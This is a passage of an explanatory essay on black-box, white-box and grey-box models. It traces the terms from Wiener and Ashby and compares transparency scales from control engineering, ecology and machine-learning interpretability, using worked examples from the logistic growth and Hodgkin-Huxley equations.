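# White-box, grey-box and black-box models, and what each can explain

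## What makes a model a black box or a white box

A model represents some part of the world, and people use it to predict, explain or control that part. It can be an equation, a computer program, a list of written rules or a small wooden car in a wind tunnel. Philosophers of science call the part a model represents its target system (*Models in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Models differ in transparency, the degree to which a person can see and understand how a model gets from input to output. People know or understand a black-box model only through its inputs and outputs. They know the inner workings of a white-box model and can follow them, though fields differ on what counts as following. Grey-box models lie in between. Some are built partly from known structure and partly by fitting to data, while others have only some of their inner workings visible. The terms grew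 out of electrical engineering in the mid-twentieth century, and people now apply them in fields ranging from ecological modelling to artificial intelligence.

### Inputs, parameters, states and outputs

Take a pond with 20 tadpoles and a few dragonfly larvae that eat them. Suppose that one larva takes about a tenth of the tadpoles in a day and two larvae take about a fifth. If n is the number of tadpoles alive today and p the number of larvae, a simple rule for tomorrow's number is

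n′ = n(1 − a·p), with a = 0.1.

With two larvae the count runs 20, 16, 12.8, and then about 10.2.

The number of larvae is an input, because something outside the model sets it. The constant a is a parameter. It stays fixed while the model runs, and the modeller has to supply its value. The number of tadpoles is the state, which the model carries over from one day to the next. An output is whatever the user chooses to read from the model, such as the number of tadpoles or whether any remain. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define the state more strictly, as a minimal, complete and independent set of variables that describes the system uniquely. In the pond, today's n and the number of larvae on each later day determine everything that follows, so yesterday's n adds no information.

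The state and the output are the same if the user reads the full count. They differ in the yes-or-no version, because the user can't tell from the output whether a pond has 2 tadpoles or 16.

### Two distinctions that people tend to merge

The pond rule is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always give the same output. Its prediction of 12.8 tadpoles is obviously wrong, because a pond can only hold a whole number of tadpoles. Bolker (2007) explains in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a textbook on ecological models, that deterministic models represent only the average behaviour of a system and leave out random variation.

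A stochastic model has random steps and gives a distribution of outcomes. If each of 20 tadpoles has a one-in-five chance of dying each day, independently of the others, an average of 16 will survive the first day. Sixteen is also the most likely result, but it occurs only about 22% of the time, so you can learn little from one run. Calder, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Computational modelling for decision-making*, a guide for people who commission and use models, note that a model with random elements needs many runs to give a representative picture, while a deterministic simulation needs only one. Simon Fraser University's *Population and Ecological Models* gives sunrise times as an everyday example of deterministic modelling and weather forecasts as an example of stochastic modelling.

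A model can treat a process as random even when the process itself is not. Bolker gives the example of a tossed coin, whose starting position and number of turns in the air determine how it lands. A modeller who cannot measure these gives heads a probability of one half. Bolker argues that, outside quantum physics, the distinction between random and determined effects is a matter of definition.

The other distinction concerns what the model represents. A mechanistic model represents the parts and interactions that produce the observed behaviour, while a phenomenological model reproduces the behaviour without representing them. Philosophers have used "phenomenological" in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter definition, under which a phenomenological model must be completely independent of theory, but calls it too strong because many such models include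 laws from theories even though the models can't be derived from those theories.

The pond rule is phenomenological if someone counted tadpoles in ponds with one larva and with two, then drew a straight line through the results. A mechanistic model might instead assume that each tadpole has a 0.9 chance of escaping each larva, so the expected number of survivors is n × 0.9ᵖ, where n is the starting number of tadpoles and p is the number of larvae. With 20 tadpoles and two larvae, the mechanistic model gives 16.2 survivors and the straight line gives 16, a difference nobody would notice in a pond. With eleven larvae, the mechanistic model gives about 6 survivors and the straight line gives minus 2.

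Bolker argues, roughly, that mechanistic models are more likely to work outside the conditions in which the system has been observed, and that users can learn something about the process from them. But these models need extra assumptions, any of which may be false. For instance, a model may ignore the fact that larvae get full, or the possibility that they get in each other's way.

The same formula can appear in different kinds of model. Bolker gives the function f(x) = ax/(b + x), which starts at zero, climbs almost in a straight line and then levels off towards a. An ecologist might use it in a mechanistic model of feeding, on the grounds that predators attack at a constant rate but lose time handling each catch. Another might use it in a phenomenological model of population growth, simply because the curve has the right shape.

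By definition, mechanistic and phenomenological models can each be either deterministic or stochastic. Bolker's table pairs mechanistic with deterministic and phenomenological with stochastic, but he warns that the association is loose. He attributes it to professional habit, since mathematicians tend to write deterministic equations for processes, while statisticians tend to fit patterns and treat the noise with care. All four combinations are possible for the pond. A line through last year's counts is phenomenological and deterministic, and becomes stochastic once a statistician adds random scatter around it. The escape formula is mechanistic and deterministic. A simulation in which each larva hunts, and each strike succeeds with some probability, is mechanistic and stochastic.

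### Where the words came from

During the Second World War, engineers working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases, and colleagues could use one if they knew what it did to a signal. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Wiener (1948) set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. He defined black boxes and white boxes in his preface to the second edition, in 1961.

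For Wiener, a black box is a device that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input voltage, but whose structure we do not necessarily know. A white box is a similar network whose builder has followed a structural plan, setting the relation between input and output to secure a result chosen in advance. He called the terms "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage", and their usage is not much more settled sixty-odd years later.

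Wiener wanted the terms to describe a procedure for imitating an unknown circuit. An engineer has a circuit too complicated to analyse, the black box, and a set of simple circuits of known design, the white boxes. The engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and one of the white boxes, multiplies their outputs together and averages the product over time. The average shows how much of that white box belongs in the imitation. With suitable feedback, a bank of white boxes can adjust its own levels until it behaves like the black box. Its internal structure, Wiener wrote, "may be vastly different", so the engineer still does not know what is in the black box.

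Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the black box a chapter. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, took the problem from engineering, where an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and must deduce what he can of its contents. Sometimes the box was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought that a doctor testing a patient with brain damage, or a psychologist watching a rat in a maze, was in much the same position.

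Ashby's method starts with a record, called a protocol, of the input and output states at each moment. For a box that has fallen from a flying saucer, the entries might show that it hums steadily at 240 cycles per second, that the hum rises to 480 when the observer pushes a switch, and that the box warms by 20°C when he hits a button. The observer then looks for regularities. If a given input and output state always lead to the same next state, he can write down the box's whole behaviour as a table of transitions. If they do not, he can widen the set of variables, like a chemist whose reaction looks erratic until he allows for traces of chloride. Or he can stop trying to predict each step and look for stable averages, which means moving from a deterministic model to a stochastic one.

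Ashby concludes that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, re-coding this record yields all the knowledge obtainable from the box "and nothing more".

### Two machines that agree on every test

For example, two sealed machines, A and B, might each have one button and one lamp. Machine A contains a switch that flips at every press, and the lamp is lit while the switch is on. Machine B contains a wheel with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Each press turns the wheel one position, returning to 0 after 3, and metal contacts light the lamp at positions 1 and 3.

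| Presses so far | Switch in machine A | Wheel in machine B | Lamp on either box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | dark |
| 1 | on | 1 | lit |
| 2 | off | 2 | dark |
| 3 | on | 3 | lit |
| 4 | off | 0 | dark |

The machines' outputs match at the start. Each press flips the switch in A and moves the wheel in B from an even position to an odd one or back, so the outputs still match after every press. An observer could therefore never tell the machines apart. A wheel with six positions, eight or any other even number would produce the same outputs, so infinitely many mechanisms fit the record.

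The two machines can fail in different ways because their mechanisms differ. If the contact at position 3 wears out, machine B lights on every fourth press instead of every second. Machine A has no such contact, so it cannot fail this way. The owner could not have told from the earlier record which failure to expect, and a repairer who guessed the wrong mechanism would order the wrong part.

Ashby makes the point with real hardware. Suppose that a circuit must conduct only when two relays, or electrically worked switches, both have current. Two contacts in series will do it, and so will any number of more elaborate networks, a result he credits to Claude Shannon. His longer example pairs a heavy wheel, which turns on a spring and drags through liquid, with an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitable values, both obey one equation:

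a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w

Here w is the input, z the output, z′ the rate at which z changes and z″ the rate at which z′ changes. The constants a, b and c stand for inertia, friction and spring stiffness in one machine, and for their electrical counterparts in the other. If the middle of each machine is covered, no test on the dials can tell them apart. The equation describes both perfectly but does not show whether a spring or a capacitor is inside. Control engineers still teach a version of this lesson. Patel, in *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization*, warns students that systems with identical input-output behaviour can differ entirely in internal structure.

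Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same observable outputs for every input the observer can try. This limit holds only for a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Someone who weighs the two lamp boxes, X-rays them or listens for a turning wheel has added an output and may well tell them apart. An observer who knows that the factory never made wheels can also use that knowledge to rule out machine B.

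Even a complete description of a machine may not let us find out everything about it. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives a theorem of Moore's that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some test can tell them apart, yet no experiment can establish which state the machine was in when the experiment began. This is because testing the machine also changes its state.

Ashby went further and argued that all real objects are black boxes. Even in a bicycle, where every link from pedal to wheel is visible, the forces that hold the metal together are hidden, and a child learns to ride without knowing anything about them. This is a fair caution, but it would make every real object a black box. In practice, people call a system a white box when they can see how it works down to the level their purpose requires. That level is the chain for a bicycle mechanic and something deeper for a metallurgist.

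### Four questions inside the word "transparent"

Someone who asks whether a model is transparent may be asking any of four questions. Published transparency scales weight these questions differently, which is one reason the same model can be rated highly transparent on one scale and highly opaque on another.

A model's knowledge may come from established theory, from data, or from both. Calder and colleagues describe black-box models as ones that fit data and trends without revealing internal workings, and say that machine learning is most valuable where people have little prior knowledge of a system but plenty of data about it. The middle case they describe, in which modellers are confident of the structure and use data only to tune some parameters, is a grey-box model in the first sense of the term.

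**Does the model represent the parts of the system?** This question again separates mechanistic models from phenomenological ones. The answer depends on how the model corresponds to its target, so a person can read every line of a model, such as the straight-line rule for the pond, and still learn nothing about what the target is made of.

**Can a person follow it?** A model can represent every part of a system faithfully and still be too complex for its developers to follow. Calder and colleagues include such complexity among the sources of uncertainty, noting that developers may not fully understand a model's behaviour. They also describe how models grow as users want new features and programmers add parameters and routines, until hardly anyone can understand the model or use it correctly.

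The bomb-sight was a black box because it was secret, though its designers presumably understood it well. White-box access is permission to inspect a system's internals, such as its code, whether or not the inspector understands them. Calder and colleagues favour open code because it makes a model's workings accessible and lets outsiders help maintain it, but they acknowledge that publication can conflict with commercial confidentiality and with the privacy of people whose data went into the model.

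The answers vary independently, as three invented cases show. The third case is a neural network, a program that learns a very large number of numerical weights from examples.

| | Source of knowledge | Represents the parts? | Can a person follow it? | Who may look inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pond rule in a journal | counts of tadpoles | no | yes, at a glance | anyone |
| Consultancy's simulation of every car in a city | road plans and rules of driving | yes | single steps, hardly the whole | the consultancy's staff |
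| Neural network with published weights, trained to forecast traffic | past traffic data | no | the arithmetic, seldom the reasons | anyone |

A planner who wants to know why closing one bridge jams a street two miles away would learn more from the simulation, provided the consultancy lets her inspect it. A journalist without a contract can inspect only the network.

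## How models are ranked by transparency, and why the rankings disagree

Control engineers, biologists, computer scientists and security testers all sort models from black to white, but by different criteria. Ranking the same few models by each field's criteria shows the disagreements most clearly.

Suppose that an ecologist wants to predict how a plant will spread over a field with room for 1,000 plants. She has five models to choose from:

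- **The logistic growth equation**, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). Here N is the number of plants, K is the number the field can hold, and r is the growth rate while the field is nearly empty. With r = 0.5 per year and K = 1,000, a field with 100 plants gains 45 a year, a field with 500 gains 125, and a field with 900 is back down to 45.
- **A stochastic grid model**, which she has written herself. It divides the field into 1,000 squares, and at each step every plant has some chance of spreading to each empty square beside it.
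- **A short decision tree**, learned from records of other fields and printed in a journal. It consists of three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the soil is wet, and each path through them ends in a prediction.
- **A tree ensemble**, which averages the predictions of 500 larger trees, each learned from a different random sample of the records. A company owns it and sells the predictions through a website.
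- **An open-weight neural network**, a deep one, trained on the same records. Its developers let anyone download the weights.

### How much physics went into the model

Control engineers usually rank a model by how much its builder knew about the system beforehand. *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification* (Ljung, 2007) defines a black-box model as one estimated from data without any specific insight into how the data arose, and sorts grey models into light and dark. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) extends this into a palette of seven shades.

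A snow-white model consists of equations that follow from physical laws, with every constant known, so the builder fits nothing to data. If the builder has to fit an unknown constant, the model becomes off-white, though many engineers would already call it grey-box.

Smoke-grey models come from what Schoukens and Ljung call "a more leisurely attitude to the physics". In their example, an engineer wants to predict the temperature of water from the voltage of an immersion heater. A linear model fails because the water is heated by power, which goes up with the square of the voltage. The engineer can therefore square the voltage first and then fit a linear model. Ljung's earlier rule was that this sort of work should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

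Models further down the ranking use less physical knowledge. For a steel-grey model, the engineer uses linear approximations, each accurate near one operating condition, such as a particular aircraft speed and altitude, and may blend several of them. For a slate-grey model, she chains together standard blocks. A block may represent something real, such as a motor with limited force, but with enough blocks she can imitate a very wide range of systems whether or not the blocks correspond to anything real. A black model is a flexible formula, such as a neural network, that she fits without any physical insight. A pit-black model predicts by averaging the outcomes of the most similar past observations, without a fitted formula.

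On this palette, the logistic equation is snow-white if the ecologist understands how crowding slows growth and has measured r and K separately, and off-white if she has to fit them. The same criteria apply to the grid model, because Schoukens and Ljung explicitly allow random disturbances in snow-white models. The tree, the ensemble and the network are black because they are built from records alone.

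As with Bolker's feeding curve, the formula alone doesn't determine how transparent a model is. A logistic equation chosen only for its S-shape would be nearly black. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an electric motor. An engineer who derives its equations carefully and one who reasons loosely get the same model, but only the careful engineer can express its two constants in terms of resistance, friction and other physical quantities.

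Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, argue that engineers have begun to use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Linear regression was traditionally called a black-box model because people fit it to data, but many now call it white-box because they can read it. The proposed terminology keeps both ideas by placing models on two axes, one running from models based mostly on prior knowledge to those based mostly on fitting, and the other measuring complexity.

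| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly prior knowledge** | True white: Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the force | Human-grey: the finite element method, which splits an object into many small pieces and solves physical equations for all of them |
| **Mostly fitting to data** | Data-grey: a decision tree | True black: a deep neural network |

### Whether each interaction is in the model

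Vyacheslav and Lev Kalmykov rank models by how far the modeller controls the interactions between a system's parts. In *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they treat phenomenological models as black boxes and mechanistic models as white boxes, and add that a fully mechanistic model must be discrete and deterministic. Their white-box models are cellular automata with logical rules, and they class models built on continuous mathematics and probability theory as black boxes.

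That makes the logistic equation a black box. With 100 plants in the field, the equation gives 45 new plants a year whether they are clumped or scattered. In a real field, plants in the middle of a clump can't spread because they have no empty ground beside them, but the equation has no term for this. The Kalmykovs argue that people who use such models can draw conclusions about mechanisms only through "indirect subjective interpretations".

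Other scientists still classify equation-based models as white-box. Rebner, Mittelstät and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics*, describe white-box models as fully mechanistic, with predictions that follow from explicit equations for known processes, and credit them with "maximal transparency". Both groups say that white-box models are mechanistic, but they disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Rebner and colleagues accept an equation for a known process, while the Kalmykovs want the model to represent the system's individual parts.

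The demand for determinism is harder to defend. The stochastic grid model contains every plant and every neighbouring square, but chance decides whether a plant spreads, so by the Kalmykovs' definition the model isn't fully mechanistic and counts as grey-box. The ecologist can still trace which plant a newcomer came from, but she can't explain why one square filled up in the third year and the one next to it didn't. That limits the model's explanation in a different way from leaving out the parts, and the Kalmykovs' scale doesn't distinguish between these limitations. It also matters that they use the scale to argue for their own kind of automaton.

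The ecologist's decision tree is also hard for them to classify. They describe symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules, as completely white. The tree is a set of if-then rules, but it was learned from data and doesn't represent plants.

### Whether a person can follow the model

In machine learning, people mostly rank models by how easily a person can understand them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He found that researchers used "interpretable" for several properties, and he distinguished three notions of transparency.

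*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and requires that a person can work through every calculation, from the inputs and parameters to the prediction, in a reasonable time. The ecologist can do this with the logistic equation and the short tree. Lipton noted that a large model can need little work per prediction. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million endings, but any one prediction takes only 20 answers, so whether the tree is simulatable depends on whether you measure its size or the work per prediction. He concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with a huge number of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

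*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as r and K do. Lipton warned against relying on these explanations too much. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune problems.

*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that modern deep learning lacked this guarantee. He also pointed out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

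Simulatability and decomposability can be tested with questions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. For the logistic equation, someone might have to give the growth rate at 900 plants, or say whether growth speeds up or slows down between 600 and 900 plants (it slows from 120 plants a year to 45). Neither kind of test has a standard protocol, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

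Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the three notions as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This nesting doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions. A linear model with three inputs called x₁, x₂ and x₃ is simulatable because anyone can calculate its output, but it isn't decomposable if nobody knows what the inputs are. A neural network with five weights is also simulatable, since it is easy to work through by hand, but it isn't algorithmically transparent because its training may end in different places from different starting points.

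The ladder looks sturdier if algorithmic transparency means something else. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, although they illustrate it with facts about training. The literature is split on this:

- *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) keeps to the training process.
- *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) has the procedure that generates the output.
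- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) has a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny.

An open-weight neural network fails Lipton's version but arguably passes the 2026 one, since anyone can inspect every multiplication. Papers also number the levels differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes simulatability the first level and algorithmic transparency the third, while *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) starts with algorithmic transparency as the lowest degree and ends with simulatability.

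Bennetot and colleagues list six families of models that people consider transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, general additive models and Bayesian models. They say these models are always algorithmically transparent, and can reach higher degrees of transparency if the variables are understandable and there aren't too many variables or rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that the audience matters. They say linear and logistic regression have all three kinds of transparency, but non-experts may still need charts or other help to understand them.

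The list of six includes the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts by finding the most similar past cases and copying or averaging their answers. Schoukens and Ljung call this approach pit-black, the very bottom of the control engineers' palette, yet it is a standard example of transparency in machine learning. Both classifications are correct, because the procedure takes one sentence to explain but contains no knowledge of the system.

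### Eight levels, with a penalty for randomness

Baqais, Baig and Grobler (2018) proposed a finer scale in a short paper for the workshop *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*. They grade an AI method on whether it involves randomisation, how complex its architecture is, how hard its underlying concept is, and how many iterations it needs. Level 1 is the most transparent.

| Level | Randomisation | Architecture | Concept | Iterations | Example |
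|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | simple | simple | few | Naive Bayes, which combines clues as if they were independent |
| 2 | no | simple | simple | many | Decision trees |
| 3 | no | simple | hard | few | Linear discriminant analysis, which separates groups with a straight boundary |
| 4 | no | simple | hard | many | Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true |
| 5 | yes | simple | simple | few or many | Hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements |
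| 6 | yes | simple | hard | few or many | Support vector machines, shallow neural networks |
| 7 | yes | complex | simple | few or many | Random forests, a type of tree ensemble |
| 8 | yes | complex | hard | few or many | Deep learning |

Every method with randomisation ranks below every method without it, though it is not obvious why. A random forest involves chance only while it is being trained and is deterministic afterwards, whereas the ecologist's grid model involves chance every time she runs it.

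Baqais and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that probabilistic methods are not opaque, because mathematical functions express their inner workings. They call the operations of a support vector machine transparent for much the same reason, yet they put support vector machines at level 6. The scale also has no level for a method with a complex architecture and no randomisation, so a deterministic system of ten thousand hand-written rules doesn't fit anywhere on it. The paper does not test whether people find level 3 methods easier to understand than level 6 methods.

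### Who may look inside

Security testers and auditors use the colours to describe how much access they have to a system's internals. They have full access in a white-box test, none in a black-box test, and partial access in a grey-box test, perhaps with a user account and some design documents.

Baqais and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Neither the defendants nor the courts could see how it calculated its scores, so it was a black box to them, however simple the calculation might have been. Credit scores raise the same problem. Lipton reports that FICO trains its credit-scoring models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, but a borrower who can't see the weights benefits little from that interpretability.

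### The same five models on every scale

The authors of these scales placed only some of the five models themselves. The other entries in the table follow from applying their criteria.

| Scale | Logistic equation | Stochastic grid model | Short decision tree | Company's tree ensemble | Open-weight neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior physical knowledge (Schoukens and Ljung) | snow-white, or off-white if fitted | snow-white, or off-white if fitted | black | black | black |
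| Knowledge and complexity (Boos and colleagues) | true white | true white, or human-grey if large | data-grey | close to true black | true black |
| Local interactions (the Kalmykovs) | black | grey | unclear | black | black |
| Simulatable (Lipton) | yes | one run on a small grid | yes | no | no |
| Decomposable (Lipton) | yes | yes | yes | single trees at most | no |
| Algorithmically transparent | not a learned model | not a learned model | yes (Bennetot and colleagues) | not on Bennetot and colleagues' list | no (Lipton) |
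| Eight levels (Baqais and colleagues) | 1 or 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Access for an outside user | white | white, if she shares the code | white | black | white |

The logistic equation is a white box to a control engineer because it can be derived from knowledge of how crowding works. It is a black box to the Kalmykovs because it leaves out the individual plants. Lipton would find it readable because a person can do the arithmetic. All three judgments can be correct at once because they use different criteria.

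The order of two models can also change from one field to another. The grid model ranks above the logistic equation on the Kalmykovs' scale but below it on the eight levels. The neural network is the most opaque of the five on most rows, but an outsider can inspect far more of it than of the company's ensemble.

### One line or several

There is a reasonable case for ranking models on a single scale of transparency. People choosing a model want an ordering, and within one field everybody knows what the ordering means. A control engineer who hears "slate-grey" learns roughly how much physics is in the model and how much work it took to build. Schoukens and Ljung use the shades of grey this way, advising users to balance their need for insight against the effort of getting it. Different scales also tend to agree about the least transparent models, such as a deep neural network whose owner keeps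 the weights secret, which everyone would call a black box.

The table shows that the criteria don't always rank the models in the same order, so anyone who wants a single ranking of all five has to decide how much weight to give readability relative to physical knowledge. There is no general answer, because the right weighting depends on what the model is for. An ecologist who wants to know where the plant will spread next should rank the grid model first, while a farmer who wants to check the forecast by hand should prefer the equation.

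Ranking models on a single line also hides differences between ways of improving them. Boos and colleagues consider an engineer who can either add a method that explains an opaque neural network's outputs or build physical laws into the network. On a single line, both changes just make the model greyer. But physical laws help most when data are scarce, while explanations help a user question a particular decision. Boos and colleagues put the results in different quadrants, where the explained network is data-grey and the physics-based one is human-grey.

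Their two axes aren't enough either, because they leave out access and don't measure comprehension separately. On their map, the move to data-grey is a move towards simplicity, but attaching an explanation to a network leaves its number of weights unchanged and only changes how well a person understands it. Boos and colleagues say that the axis from fitting to prior knowledge also reflects interpretability, and that complexity makes a model harder to understand, so comprehension is partly on both axes.

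A teaching example from Rebner and colleagues suggests that comprehension needs separate treatment. Students begin with a statistical model that predicts what share of the cells in a culture are alive from the light that passes through it. They treat it as a black box, because it predicts well and they don't know why. Then they study a controlled experiment and a second analysis, which help them separate the light that molecules absorb from the light that cells scatter. Rebner and colleagues describe this as a move towards a grey-box perspective. The predictive model could be unchanged at the end of the lesson, and on Ljung's definition it would still be a black box.

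So it seems better to rank models on each criterion separately, even though this makes the answer longer. Doing so matters most for the term "grey-box". If someone offers the ecologist a grey-box model, it might be a sound equation with one unknown constant, a neural network with some physics built in, or a program whose owner has let her read the manual but not the code.

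## Equations, which describe totals and can hide the parts

The logistic equation, which control engineers call white and the Kalmykovs call black, is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published it in 1838, so biologists also call it the Verhulst model:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Suppose one plant arrives in an empty field with room for 300. As before, N is the number of plants, r is the growth rate while the field is nearly empty, and K is the number the field can hold, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The bracket is the share of the field still free. It starts close to 1, so early growth is almost exponential, and it falls to zero when N reaches K.

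To solve the equation, put everything containing N on one side and split the fraction in two:

(1/N + 1/(K − N)) dN = r dt

Integrating both sides shows that N/(K − N), the ratio of taken places to free ones, grows exponentially. Rearranging for N gives

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), where A = (K − N₀)/N₀

and N₀ is the starting number. With K = 300, r = 0.5 and N₀ = 1, A is 299.

| Time | Plants | Growth per unit of time |
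|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 46 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 33.3 |
| 12 | 172 | 36.7 |
| 16 | 273 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 296 | 2.0 |

The curve is S-shaped. Growth peaks when the field is half full, at about time 11.4, and the peak rate is rK/4, or 37.5 plants per unit of time.

### What the equation reveals and what it leaves out

Anyone who can do the algebra can see how the two parameters act. Doubling r runs the same curve at twice the speed, so the field reaches 100 plants at time 5 instead of time 10. Doubling K has almost no effect at first. At time 4, a field with room for 600 plants has 7.3, compared with 7.2 in the smaller field. The difference only becomes obvious later, so K is hard to estimate from early counts.

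The equation can't show which plant displaced which, because it tracks only the total number of plants, which at time 4 includes a fifth of a plant. Random versions of the model count whole plants and include chance. The equation also doesn't explain why K is 300. The modeller supplies that number, and very different fields can have the same K.

For example, suppose plants in field A never die, and each produces 0.5 × (1 − N/300) new plants per unit of time, so crowding reduces only births. In field B, each plant always produces 0.8 new plants per unit of time, and crowding raises the death rate, which is 0.3 + N/600 per plant. Subtracting deaths from births gives the same logistic equation for both fields, with r = 0.5 and K = 300. Yet when the fields are full, no plants are born or die in field A, while in field B 240 plants die and 240 replace them per unit of time.

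If a farmer sprays both fields with something that halves births, Field A stays at 300, because it had no births to halve. Field B falls to 60, where the reduced birth rate of 0.4 again equals the death rate. The logistic equation fitted both fields perfectly, but it did not show that they would respond differently.

### Do such equations explain anything?

*A white-box model of S-shaped and double S-shaped single-species population growth* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2015) says Verhulst's model has a "completely non-mechanistic black-box nature". It puts most of the basic equations of ecology in the same class, including the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species, because none of them represents individuals. Its standard for a white box is a mechanical watch in a transparent case.

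Most mathematical biologists would disagree with this description of their work. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* (Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues, 2026) classes ordinary and partial differential equations as mechanistic models, alongside simulations of individuals, and says they are interpretable and give biological insight. This is close to the control engineers' position.

The logistic equation can be derived from the behaviour of individuals. Suppose that each plant sends out seeds at rate r, that each seed lands on a random spot in the field, and that it grows only if the spot is free. A share N/K of the spots is taken, so the plants add rN(1 − N/K) newcomers per unit of time. Someone who uses the equation on this basis knows what it assumes about the parts. The assumption that seeds land at random is plausible for seeds carried by the wind, but poor for the lawn grasses that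 the Kalmykovs study, which spread into neighbouring ground through underground stems. Their complaint is therefore reasonable for their own grasses, but it doesn't show that every use of the equation is a black box.

### The nerve impulse as a test case

Philosophers have fought this dispute most thoroughly over a better set of equations. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction and Excitation in Nerve*, modelled the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They worked on the giant fibre of the squid, using an apparatus that held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value while they measured the current. Their main equation adds up the current through a patch of membrane:

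I = C·dV/dt + g_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + g_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + g_L·(V − V_L)

Here I is the total current and V the voltage across the membrane. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor of size C. The other terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. Each g is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily those ions can cross, and each bracket is the difference between V and the voltage at which their net flow would stop.

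The quantities n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and set how much of each conductance is available. All three follow equations of one form:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend on voltage. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls, shutting off the sodium flow, while n increases and potassium flows out, bringing the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these rates to their measurements at fixed voltages, then used them to calculate a freely travelling pulse. The calculated pulse moved at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real fibre.

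The term n⁴ has a possible physical interpretation. If four particles must all be in position before potassium can pass, and each is in position with probability n, then the chance that all four are in position is n⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley had a similar mechanism in mind but declined to claim that it was correct. They wrote that the equations' success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism of permeability change" they had imagined, and thought that equations of a very different form could have done as well. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the potassium data slightly better, but they didn't think the improvement justified the extra complication.

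The philosopher Carl Craver agrees with them. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), he argues that the equations describe the time course of the pulse without explaining it, because they don't show how the membrane changes its conductance. On his view, the explanation came later, when biologists discovered the ion channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane and open or close as the voltage changes. Craver accepts that the model contains laws of physics and chemistry and that features of the pulse follow from them, but he denies that deriving something from laws is enough to explain it.

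Marcel Weber disagrees in *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008). He argues that the model is explanatory despite the curve-fitting and the false assumptions about mechanism, because its generalisations continue to hold under intervention and its parts can be changed separately. For example, pufferfish poison blocks the sodium current but not the potassium current, and a modeller can represent this by setting g_Na to zero and leaving the other terms unchanged.

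Arnon Levy defends the model differently in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). He thinks it leaves out molecular detail on purpose. Many tiny events occur in a patch of membrane, and the equations explain the whole cell's behaviour as their combined result. Adding the shape of each protein would not improve that explanation.

Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks what the equations are supposed to explain. They explain why the voltage shoots up and comes back down, since one can follow the sodium and potassium currents through each stage. But α and β are just fitted curves, so Craver is right that the equations don't explain why the membrane lets more sodium through at a higher voltage.

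The logistic equation does worse on Weber's test than the nerve equations. It merges births and deaths into a single r and a single K, which is why the farmer's spray surprised everybody. It can still explain an S-shaped curve by Levy's standard, provided that local accidents average out, but it doesn't explain the value of K.

### How a machine searches for an equation

Verhulst, Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of their equations themselves. In symbolic regression, a program searches for the form as well as the constants, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the constants of a given form, such as a straight line. Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the length of its year, is a convenient example.

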